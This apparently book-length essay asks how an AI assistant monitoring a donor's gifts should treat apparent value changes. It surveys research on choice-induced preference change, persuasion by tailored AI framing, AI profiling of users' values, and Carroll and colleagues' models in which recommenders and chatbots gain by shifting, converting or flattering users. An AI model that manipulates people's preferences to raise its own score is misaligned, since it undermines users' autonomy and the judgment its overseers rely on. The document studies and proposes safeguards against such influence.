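In all these experiments, the false statement is about which option a person picked. A monitor is usually right about which gifts a donor made, unless the donor's partner made some of them, and is more likely to be wrong about what the gifts show about the donor's values. The donor can check a claim about a gift against a bank statement but has no similar record of how much they care about neighbours, which could make a claim about their values easier to accept. But people may have firmer views about their values than about strangers' faces, and Taya and colleagues found that participants who had noticed one swap were more likely to notice others when they had been certain of their choice.

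### The dispute over choosing and liking

If people come to like something more because they believe they chose it, even an accurate report about their choices could change their preferences. Psychologists have studied this possibility, called choice-induced preference change, since the 1950s.

There are two main explanations for why people's choices can change their preferences. According to cognitive dissonance theory, choosing between two equally good options is uncomfortable, because the rejected one has attractions and the chosen one has faults. People relieve the discomfort by raising their opinion of what they chose and lowering their opinion of what they gave up. According to self-perception theory, people who have no clear sense of their own preferences work them out by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. The second theory applies more directly to a monitor, since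 a report of recent gifts gives the donor more of their own behaviour to observe.

In the usual experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down. In 2010, Chen and Risen showed that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed.

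Suppose the donor rates both a local and a distant cause at 7 out of 10. Ratings contain noise, and over many occasions the donor's ratings would average 7.5 for the local cause and 6.5 for the distant one. When the donor has to choose, they will probably pick the local cause, because they have preferred it all along. When they rate the causes again, the expected ratings are 7.5 and 6.5. The gap has grown from zero to one point, although the choice did not change the donor's preference.

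Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated thousands of free-choice experiments with participants whose preferences never changed. The simulated ratings spread apart after difficult choices and hardly at all after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts. Researchers therefore could not tell from decades of results whether dissonance or a statistical artefact had produced this pattern.

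One remedy is to add a control condition in which people rate the items twice before choosing. The choice can't influence ratings made before it, so any spreading in this condition is an artefact, and researchers can subtract it. In their first study of this kind, Chen and Risen found no effect after this subtraction. When they made the choice more meaningful, they found a borderline effect.

Another remedy is a blind choice, which cannot reveal a preference because the person chooses before seeing the options. In an experiment described by Izuma and Murayama, Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on the screen too fast to read, but showed them only a meaningless string of letters. Participants chose left or right and then learned which destination they had supposedly picked. They later rated that destination higher than before, but their ratings did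 not change when a computer made the choice for them.

Across four studies that controlled for the artefact, Izuma and Murayama calculated an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier review of studies that did not control for it found an average of 0.61. Choosing seems to change what people like, but by less than half as much as psychologists had thought.

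How long the change lasts is uncertain. One group reported that it persisted for about three years, but Izuma and Murayama point out that the published results do not show a significant difference from the control condition at the later date.

Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, tested whether telling people the truth undoes the effect. Japanese participants believed they were choosing the face they preferred from two that each flashed for a hundredth of a second, but both flashes showed the same irrelevant face. Participants then saw two new faces, one marked as their choice, and later rated the marked faces higher than before. In a final experiment with 22 people, the researchers explained the trick in writing and aloud before the second rating, but ratings of the marked faces still rose.

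This suggests that withdrawing a monitor's mistaken report may not remove its effect. The evidence is thin, though. Everyone in the final experiment heard the explanation, so the researchers can't say whether it reduced the effect, and the difference between marked and unmarked faces was only borderline afterward.

The results also depended on what participants thought they were choosing. When Nakamura and Kawabata asked participants to choose the face they did *not* prefer, or the rounder face, ratings of the marked faces did not change significantly. A report that describes gifts as signs of what the donor cares about may therefore have more influence than one that only lists them, but these experiments tested neither kind of report.

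### When a machine describes the person

Studies of recommender systems provided early evidence that people's answers can shift towards a computer's estimate of their tastes. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked users of a film website to re-rate films. The site displayed a predicted rating beside each film, and the researchers had raised or lowered some of the predictions. The new ratings moved towards the displayed numbers. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, found a similar effect, which grew with the size of the distortion. But a displayed number can influence the rating someone enters without changing how much they enjoy the film.

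In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people something closer to a monitor's report, a statement of what an AI had supposedly concluded about their morals. Participants again chose between two kidney patients, one who would live longer and one who had more dependents. In the first study, 91 people made ten such decisions. They then read, at random, either that an AI model had found that they cared a lot about life expectancy or that it had found that they cared a lot about dependents. When they made the same ten decisions again in a different order, neither group's choices had moved detectably towards the assessment it had been given.

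In the second study, 322 people received the assessment, supposedly based on a short questionnaire, before making any decisions about patients. Some also had to say immediately whether they agreed with it.

| What participants read first | Decisions for the patient who would live longer | p-value, compared with no assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 45% | |
| They care more about life expectancy | 56% | 0.056 |
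| The same, with a question about whether they agree | 56% | 0.057 |
| They care more about dependents | 40% | 0.31 |
| The same, with a question about whether they agree | 49% | 0.85 |

Chan and colleagues see some evidence of influence here, but it is weak because the tests were one-sided and even the lowest p-values were above the usual threshold of 0.05. The size of the effect is also unclear. With the published standard deviations of 10 to 13 percentage points and about 65 people in each group, a difference of 11 points would be more than five standard errors, and its p-value would be far below 0.056. Either the standard deviations or the tests must describe something other than ordinary differences between participants.

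The contrast between the two studies is more useful. A random assessment had no detectable effect on people who had just made ten decisions of their own. Chan and colleagues suggest that these people may have settled on a rule, which was easy to do because one of the two patients was the same every time. The donor has made a hundred gifts and may be just as hard to sway. But the first study had only 32 people in one of its groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

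An assistant that knows a person's values can also influence their decisions by framing its advice around those values. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed pharmaceutical companies as investments, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, without changing the evidence or the recommendation.

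With the tailored framing, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without it. Most of the extra movement was towards the AI's ranking. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as detectably more correct, trustworthy or likeable. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would not have learned that its assistant was changing people's decisions. However, the experiment tested persuasion, not the effect of telling people about themselves. A monitor can report a change without arguing for anything, but it becomes much more like this AI if it also recommends giving locally.

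### People reading an AI's account of their values

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had twenty participants chat with an AI companion for about a month and fill in a standard questionnaire on 19 values. They then had a language model answer the same questionnaire as each participant, using only the chats, and showed participants its answers and reasons to see how they responded. On a six-point scale, the model's answer matched the participant's own 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Answers picked at random would come within one point at most half the time.

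One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. He read this reason and accepted it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But his not mentioning national security in a month of small talk is hardly evidence that he doesn't care about it. A monitor could make the same mistake with a donor who cares about neighbours but helps them in person, because that help wouldn't appear in the record of gifts.

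Other participants disagreed with the model. One laughed at it for treating a cheap kebab as a sign of how much he valued wealth, and another rejected the claim that he wanted power over people. Some found the account useful. One participant had rated caring for nature highly, but the model rated her low on it, and she thought this was fair because she did little about it. Two others realised that they had misread questions. When participants were asked to pick the better picture of their values without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 chose the one based on their own questionnaire.

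Yun and colleagues worry that fluent explanations can lead people to accept positions that aren't their own. Their interviews show that this can happen but not how often, because the study had no comparison group and participants did not fill in the questionnaire again. The man who doubted his answer about security, for example, may have returned to it soon after.

The researchers also warn that describing someone's values can make a temporary state seem permanent. Some of their participants had chatted during exams or periods of anxiety. If an assistant describes the donor as someone who now puts neighbours first, based on gifts made in the month after a flood, the donor may keep acting to fit that description after the cleanup is over.

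### Four ways to get it wrong

Suppose first that the assistant tells a donor their values have changed when they haven't, and the donor believes it. The earlier calculation put the probability of a shift at 19% after four local gifts in ten, so an assistant that reported one at that point would be wrong about four times in five. The donor's response could then hide the error. If the report alone lowered the rate of distant gifts from 90% to 75%, the monitor's running total would rise by an average of 0.04 per gift instead of falling by 0.23. Evidence for a shift would slowly accumulate because of the report itself.

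The drop to 75% is a made-up example, because nobody has measured how much such a report would change people's giving. A service with many users could measure it by holding back a random half of its reports for a few months and comparing how the two groups give in the meantime. Comparing users who accept a report with users who reject it would not work, because it would introduce another form of Chen and Risen's artefact. People who really had changed would be more common among those who accept the report, so the two groups' later gifts would differ even if the report had no effect.

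The opposite error is to treat a real change as a lapse. An assistant might tell the donor that the local gifts are out of character and offer to restore the usual pattern. The donor may agree, especially if the gifts felt partly accidental.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *The right face at the wrong place*, created a similar situation in the laboratory. Eighty people used a mouse to choose between faces under four conditions. When the computer secretly swapped the faces, people accepted the wrong one 77% of the time. In another condition, the computer pushed the cursor towards the unwanted face but displayed the one the person had wanted. People rejected that face 59% of the time, saying they preferred the other one. A donor who made a local gift through a confusing web page might likewise disown it, even though it went where they wanted.

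When participants chose again later, their odds of picking a face they had wrongly rejected were lower by a factor of about 2.6. Vogel and colleagues take this as a sign that the rejection changed participants' preferences. But participants decided for themselves which faces to reject, and they may have been more likely to reject a face they had only slightly preferred. They would then have been less likely to choose it again even if rejecting it had not changed their preferences.

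A monitor can also miss a real change and report nothing. This avoids the risks of a false report, but if the assistant keeps making recommendations from the old model, each suggestion of a distant cause, shown with a predicted match, could pull the donor back towards their former pattern, as the displayed ratings did for films. If people remember their old attitudes as resembling their new ones, the donor may also not realise that there is a change to tell the assistant about.

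The last error is to let someone else see the inference, which reveals both what a person used to value and what they value now. The donor's partner might see it on a shared account, or the distant charity might buy it to decide whom to ask for money. The consequences could be much worse for someone who is moving away from their family's religion or politics. If the inference is a false alarm, the donor may never find out that others have seen it, and so may never get to correct it.

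Similarly, 14 of the 20 participants in the chatbot study did not feel uneasy about seeing an analysis of their own conversations, but 17 were concerned about companies using the technology to profile people's values. Several wanted an accurate profile for themselves and a more selective one for others. The profiles can also expose people who never used the system. Participants had talked about a mother's politics and a roommate's habits, and Yun and colleagues note that an assistant could profile those people's values without their consent. They recommend that users be able to see, limit and revoke what a system infers.

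The simplest protection is for the monitor to keep suspected changes out of the profile that other services can read until the donor confirms them, and to delete those the donor rejects. Notifications need the same care, because a message on a locked phone saying that the donor's values may have changed discloses the inference to anyone nearby.

### Asserting, asking and showing

The same four local gifts could lead to three different messages.

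| Approach | Message to the donor | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Assert a change | "You now care more about your neighbours than you used to." | Chan and colleagues compared random assertions about values with no assertion |
| Ask about it | "Have your priorities in giving changed?" | Chan and colleagues asked some people whether they agreed, but only after an assertion |
| Show the choices | "Four of your last ten gifts were local. Before that, it was about one in ten." | Taya and colleagues displayed single choices, some of them false, and asked for explanations |

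None of these experiments compared the three approaches or told people that their values had changed over time, so any ranking of the three is an extrapolation.

Telling the donor that their values have changed looks like the worst choice while the evidence is weak. It gives them a conclusion they can't check, and it is false whenever the mismatch came from noise, a context switch or a bad model. The tests of random assertions don't show that it would do much harm, but the donor gains nothing from it that they couldn't get from seeing the gifts.

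A question lets the donor draw the conclusion, but its wording can still suggest one. "Why have you started to care more about your neighbours?" assumes a change and asks the donor to justify it. Researchers on choice blindness worry most about this combination, because political attitudes shifted further when people had to defend the altered answer. It is safer to ask whether anything has changed, and to ask for reasons only if the donor says yes. Even a neutral question may lead the donor to consider a change they had not thought of. The condition for when an assistant should ask includes the user's time and the risk of a misleading answer, but not this effect.

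Showing the choices keeps the message to facts, but someone has to select which choices to show. If 10 of the donor's first 100 gifts were local, and so were 4 of the next 10, the assistant could truthfully report "4 of your last 10", which suggests a change, or "14 of your last 110", which hides it. A chart of all the gifts by date would avoid that choice. It should also show where each gift was made and from whose account, because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people may accept a partner's gifts as their own and then find reasons for them.

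Yun and colleagues suggest adding friction to explanations, such as a statement of uncertainty, the snippets of evidence behind the inference, and the reasons for a different reading. For the donor, the assistant could add that a donor whose values had not changed would make four or more local gifts in ten about once in 75 tries, and that neighbourhood appeals or a change in the distant programme could also explain the local gifts. They also propose prompts such as "what changed since last week?", which, like the question about neighbours, assume a change. Yun and colleagues did not test any of these ideas.

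The order of the steps may also matter. An assistant could first ask the donor what they care about in giving, then show the gifts, and only then discuss explanations. The assistant would not have influenced the donor's first answer, and comparing it with later answers would show whether seeing the gifts had changed it. A donor who had stated a position might also be harder to sway, as the people who had already made ten kidney decisions seemed to be. But they might equally feel bound by what they had just said and deny a real change.

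Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to receive an assertion, a question, a display of their choices, or no message, and then recording what they choose. If the effect were 0.26 standard deviations, the corrected estimate for choice-induced preference change, each group would need about 230 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups. Researchers would also have to follow participants for more than two weeks, since the shift in ratings of faces had disappeared by then, while the shift in political attitudes had lasted at least a week.

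## Whether the old model or the new choice should count

Suppose the donor's values really have shifted, from weights of 0.8 on good done and 0.6 on closeness to about 0.52 and 0.85. An assistant that manages the donor's giving has to send the next gift either to a distant cause or to a local one that does 1 unit less good per pound but is 1 unit closer. The distant cause scores 0.2 points higher under the old weights, and the local cause scores 0.33 points higher under the new ones. More data won't settle which weights the assistant should use, because both sets describe the donor correctly, at different times.

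### The person now living

One answer is that present values should decide, because the donor who exists today owns the money and will live with the result. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* defends this position in the extreme case of a patient who left instructions for their own medical care and has since lost the attitudes behind them. It argues that respecting people's autonomy requires honouring only their current desires. *How should we treat our future selves?* proposes that a future self's "right to an open present" morally limits planning ahead. This right gives the future self a claim to act on their own principles even if an earlier self held different ones.

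But some present desires last only as long as the situation that produces them. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling gives the examples of going off a high diving board, staying awake, panicking and going on spending binges. In such cases, people's preferences change at the moment of action, and they would have prevented the change if they could. A diver who climbs back down the ladder is acting on a present desire but may regret it by the evening. This is a good reason for a monitor to wait and see whether a change lasts, but not to overrule a value shift, which is lasting by definition. A more serious objection is that someone else may have produced the donor's present values through deception or pressure.

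### Promises to an earlier self

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who tried to stop even a lasting change in his values from counting. In the example, quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), a young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should see the man who asks as his "corrupted later self", and in time his ideals do fade.

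The young man can argue that his wife made the promise to him, and that only the person who receives a promise can release someone from it. If the older landowner is in effect another person, he can't release her. The young man also foresaw this exact request, so his wife can't assume he didn't consider it.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) gives a reason to think of the landowner as another person. He distinguishes two relations between a person's earlier and later selves. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the later action. Continuity is a chain of such links. A woman of 70 may remember nothing from when she was 20 but still be continuous with her younger self through the days between. Connectedness can weaken, unlike continuity, which either holds or doesn't. If 5% of the links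 were lost each year, about 36% would remain after 20 years. Parfit argues that past commitments bind a person less as connectedness weakens.

This argument also counts against the young Russian, because the more the landowner is a different person from him, the less right he had to give away the landowner's property.

Contract law usually holds people to promises they regret, but *Binding Future Selves* (2014) describes exceptions courts have made on matters of great personal significance. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a Massachusetts court refused to enforce a form that would have let a woman use frozen embryos after her marriage ended, because her former husband no longer wanted to become a father with her. An ordinary contract also protects someone who relied on it, but an instruction to oneself has no second party to protect. If the donor promised a distant clinic five years of support and the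 clinic hired a nurse, the donor owes the clinic something even if their values have changed.

An AI assistant could take the role of the Russian's wife. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

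Medicine offers a precedent for following the earlier instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that when patients can't decide for themselves, a surrogate may try to make the choice they would have made. If a patient made that decision in advance, following it respects their "precedent autonomy". This precedent applies less well to Alice and the donor because they can both still decide for themselves, and a patient who can still decide may normally change an advance directive.

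An earlier instruction has the strongest claim to override a later request when the person foresaw the change, named the request to refuse, and was thinking more clearly then than now. Alice's instruction may meet all three conditions, but the donor's record of past gifts meets none. The record shows what the donor used to prefer, but the donor never promised to keep preferring it.

### Giving every self a share

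In the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's 2019 theory, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a person facing a decision should use a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves, which can include past, present and future ones. This is appealing because neither the young Russian nor the landowner gets to ignore the other. People already do something similar when they save for an old age in which they expect to want different things.

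For the donor's next gift, let s be the share of the old self and 1 − s the share of the new one. The average advantage of the distant cause is

0.2s − 0.33(1 − s)

This is positive only if s is above 62%, so an equal split would send the gift to the local cause. But the calculation assumes that a point means the same to both selves, and we can't test that from choices between causes. If the new self cared twice as much about charity overall, it would favor the local cause by 0.66 points, and the old self would need a share of 77% to outweigh it.

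Carroll and colleagues add that nobody has a clear way to choose the shares. If a person reconsiders them at every decision, even reasonable shares can lead to inconsistent plans, such as starting a project for one self and abandoning it for another. The donor's present values may also already include some concern for what they used to want, in which case the average would count the old self twice.

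### Good and bad causes of change

Perhaps how a person came to hold a value matters more than when. On this view, a change deserves respect if it came from reflection or experience, but not if it came from pressure, deception or narrowed options.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines how narrowed options can change what people want. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people unintentionally stop wanting what they can't have. If an assistant stopped listing distant charities, the donor might come to feel that strangers had never mattered much to them. The donor's new values would be sincere, but they would be a poor reason to keep distant charities off the list.

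Experience can work in the opposite way, by showing people something they could not have appreciated before. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know beforehand what it will be like and it also changes what they care about. Having a child is the standard example. A childless person's values are a poor guide to whether parenthood would be worthwhile, because they don't know what it is like. But a parent's values aren't neutral either, because parenthood helped to produce them. If the donor has spent a year working in a shelter, the old model describes someone who had never done so, and its predictions shouldn't automatically override what the donor learned there.

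The main objection to judging values by their causes is that people don't choose most of those causes, such as their parents, schools, poverty and luck. Someone who grew up with few options may deeply value the life they made, and an assistant that discounted their wishes for that reason would treat them as less able to run their own life. Sorting causes into good and bad also requires a standard, and the person's old and new selves may disagree about that standard too.

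One proposed standard is the person's own approval. Carroll and colleagues describe an exchange about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forbidding any. Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. Pettigrew replies that this standard fails when the nudge also changes how people judge, and he asks for their approval both before and after the nudge. His test would rule out much manipulation, but also any change that a person resists at first and is grateful for later.

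### A model in which the values can change

Carroll and colleagues turn these disagreements into mathematics. AI researchers usually describe a decision problem with a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a fixed reward function. The system looks for the plan with the highest expected total reward. In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, the person also has a "cognitive state", written θ, with a separate reward function for each value of θ. What happens next follows the probabilities

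T(next situation, next θ | situation, θ, action)

An action can therefore change both the world and how the person judges it. The state θ can include beliefs and moods as well as values, because current methods for learning rewards don't cleanly separate them. To choose a plan, the system needs a rule for which θ to use when evaluating each step.

The rule can change the answer completely. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry would make him unhappy. An assistant can encourage him or leave him alone. Suppose it plans over a four-year period, and Derek is not a poet in the first year. He values each year of poetry at +10 while he isn't a poet and at −10 while he is. He always values a year without poetry at 0, and his ambition returns whenever he stops writing.

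| What Derek does in years 2 to 4 | Judged by his initial values | Judged by his values at the time | Judged by his final values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poetry | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Poetry in all three years | **+30** | −30 | −30 |
| Poetry in years 2 and 3, then none | +20 | −20 | **+20** |

The best score in each column is in bold, and no other plan would beat it. Judged by Derek's initial values, the best plan is to encourage him every year, however miserable he becomes. Judged by his values at the time, it is to leave him alone. Judged by his final values, it is two unhappy years of poetry followed by a timely stop, because he ends up glad to have been a poet. In this last case, the assistant scores well by influencing the values Derek will use to judge it.

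Judging each year by the person's values at the time fails in another of the researchers' examples, though it seems sensible for Derek. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time the system promotes them to him, he rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later time +100. Leaving him alone earns +10 a step. Over three steps, converting Bob earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30, so the system converts him.

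Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but she is glad of the nudges once she has energy. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob. No rule based only on the numbers can produce both judgments, which supports the view that the cause of a change matters.

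The researchers say that an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every plan that best meets it makes their values develop differently than if the system had done nothing. They compared eight objectives, including the three in the table. Each one either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable plan. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time resemble the rule that converts Bob. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies is closer to judging by final values, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

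Planning over a shorter period does not reliably remove the incentive. A system that looks only one step ahead would not convert Bob, but it might show him clickbait, which gets immediate attention but reduces trust over time.

The most cautious of the eight objectives lets the system act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. For Derek, Bob and Diana, this means the system does nothing. These small examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people.

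### What would have happened otherwise

If the cause of a change matters, a monitor has to consider whether its own operator was the cause. Suppose the assistant has been listing local causes first, and the donor's rate of distant gifts has fallen from 90% to 60%. The list may have changed the donor, or a year at the shelter may have. If both explanations predict the same gifts, we can't tell from the record which is right. A log of what the assistant displayed shows that it could have influenced the donor, but not that it did. To establish that, we would need evidence of what the donor would have given with a different list.

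Nobody can observe whether a particular donor would have changed without seeing local causes first, but an experiment with many donors can estimate the average effect of the order. Suppose the rate fell from 90% to 60% among donors who saw local causes first, but only to 80% among donors who saw the causes in random order. Showing local causes first would then account for 20 points of the 30-point drop.

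Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting such effects before a company releases a system. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to simulate how the users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compared the result with the users' initial preferences and with their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would develop under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

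The test used 10,000 histories of ten choices each from simulated users. Each user's preference was a point on a circle, and in the main experiments users started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting their preferences there. They then scored the chosen items by how much different versions of the same user would value them.

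| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-term planning produced the most engagement, but with items that users would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The penalty trained the system to raise the scores in the last two columns, so the higher scores there show that the training worked, not that users were better off. The researchers also set up the simulation so that a long-term planner would benefit from shifting people's preferences, which may not be true of every real service.

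The researchers calculated these scores using exact knowledge of how the simulated users change. A real company would have only the learned model, so they also trained and scored recommenders with that. The learned model ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the total score of the one without a penalty, at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. For the system with the penalty, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52. An operator who relied on such estimates could therefore badly underestimate how much a manipulative system changes people.

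Users' preferences also drifted under random recommendations, in the direction opposite to the way the unpenalised systems pushed them. A monitor that attributed every change from a user's initial preferences to the recommender would therefore be wrong in some cases. It would also underestimate the recommender's effect if it measured that effect from the initial preferences, because the recommender had to reverse the natural drift.

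### Limits on influence instead of a ban

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the premise that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want. They propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much |
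| Reflective endorsement | The person's final preferences approve of how things went |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would be under a baseline system, and don't move too fast |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind the preferences don't grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

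The constraints make up for some of one another's weaknesses. Reflective endorsement alone would allow Bob's conversion, because he would endorse it afterwards, but epistemic integrity would rule it out if the conspiracy theories were false.

An assistant could also influence the donor more subtly, by showing them moving and accurate stories about neighbours but never any about strangers. The donor may form no false beliefs and end up with consistent values and no regrets. The main obstacle to counting the new choice is then bounded influence, which depends on the baseline and on how much change the designer permits, both of which Kanwal and Tran leave open.

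Their formula for bounded influence can also miss large changes, because it measures only the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. Suppose an assistant was equally likely to raise or lower the donor's weight on closeness by 0.3, while the baseline left it alone. The expected weight would be the same with the assistant as under the baseline, so the assistant would pass even though it was certain to change the donor substantially. The 2024 definition of influence by Carroll and colleagues would detect the difference because it compares the probabilities of all possible outcomes.

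The proposal also gives little protection to earlier commitments. Reflective endorsement uses final preferences, so it favours the landowner over the young Russian. Inner coherence doesn't protect the young man either, because the landowner can resolve the conflict between his ideals and his wealth by giving up the ideals. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when a person is already heading towards harm, such as addiction. They report no experiments and present the constraints as a starting point whose details depend on further moral choices.

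### What a monitor should do

The positions lead to different instructions in the donor's case. The last column covers the case where the donor once told the assistant to keep giving abroad even if they later asked it to stop.

| What counts | With no earlier instruction | With an earlier instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | Update silently once the shift is clear | Let the donor cancel it |
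| Earlier commitments | Update, because past gifts are not a promise | Hold to it |
| Every self | Move part of the way towards the new weights | Give it some weight, but not a veto |
| The cause of the change | Ask what led to it, and wait if the assistant may be responsible | Hold to it if pressure or deception caused the change, and otherwise let the donor cancel it |

Silently updating the model is hard to justify even if only the donor's present values count. The donor can't correct an inference they don't know about, and the new weights are the assistant's estimate rather than something the donor said. Asking the donor better respects their present authority, although the question may influence the answer.

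Waiting is most useful when a decision is hard to reverse. The donor can redirect a monthly gift next month, but the Russian can't recover land he has given to the peasants. The assistant could follow the new weights for small gifts but ask the donor to confirm a large bequest twice, some months apart. A delay could also be a compromise between an earlier instruction and a later request to cancel it. If Alice's assistant agreed to cancel her instruction a week after she asked, she could still act on a lasting change of mind, but not on a passing craving.

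If the assistant may have caused the shift, updating the model would risk reinforcing the assistant's effect, and asking the donor might not reveal it. Carroll and colleagues warn that someone whom a system has changed may sincerely ask for more of the same. But keeping the old model would disregard a change that is now real. The assistant could instead show local and distant causes in random order for several months before it updates the model. If the donor returned to distant causes, the old order had probably been sustaining the local gifts. If the local gifts continued, the donor's new values would no longer depend on the order of the list, although the list might still have started the change.
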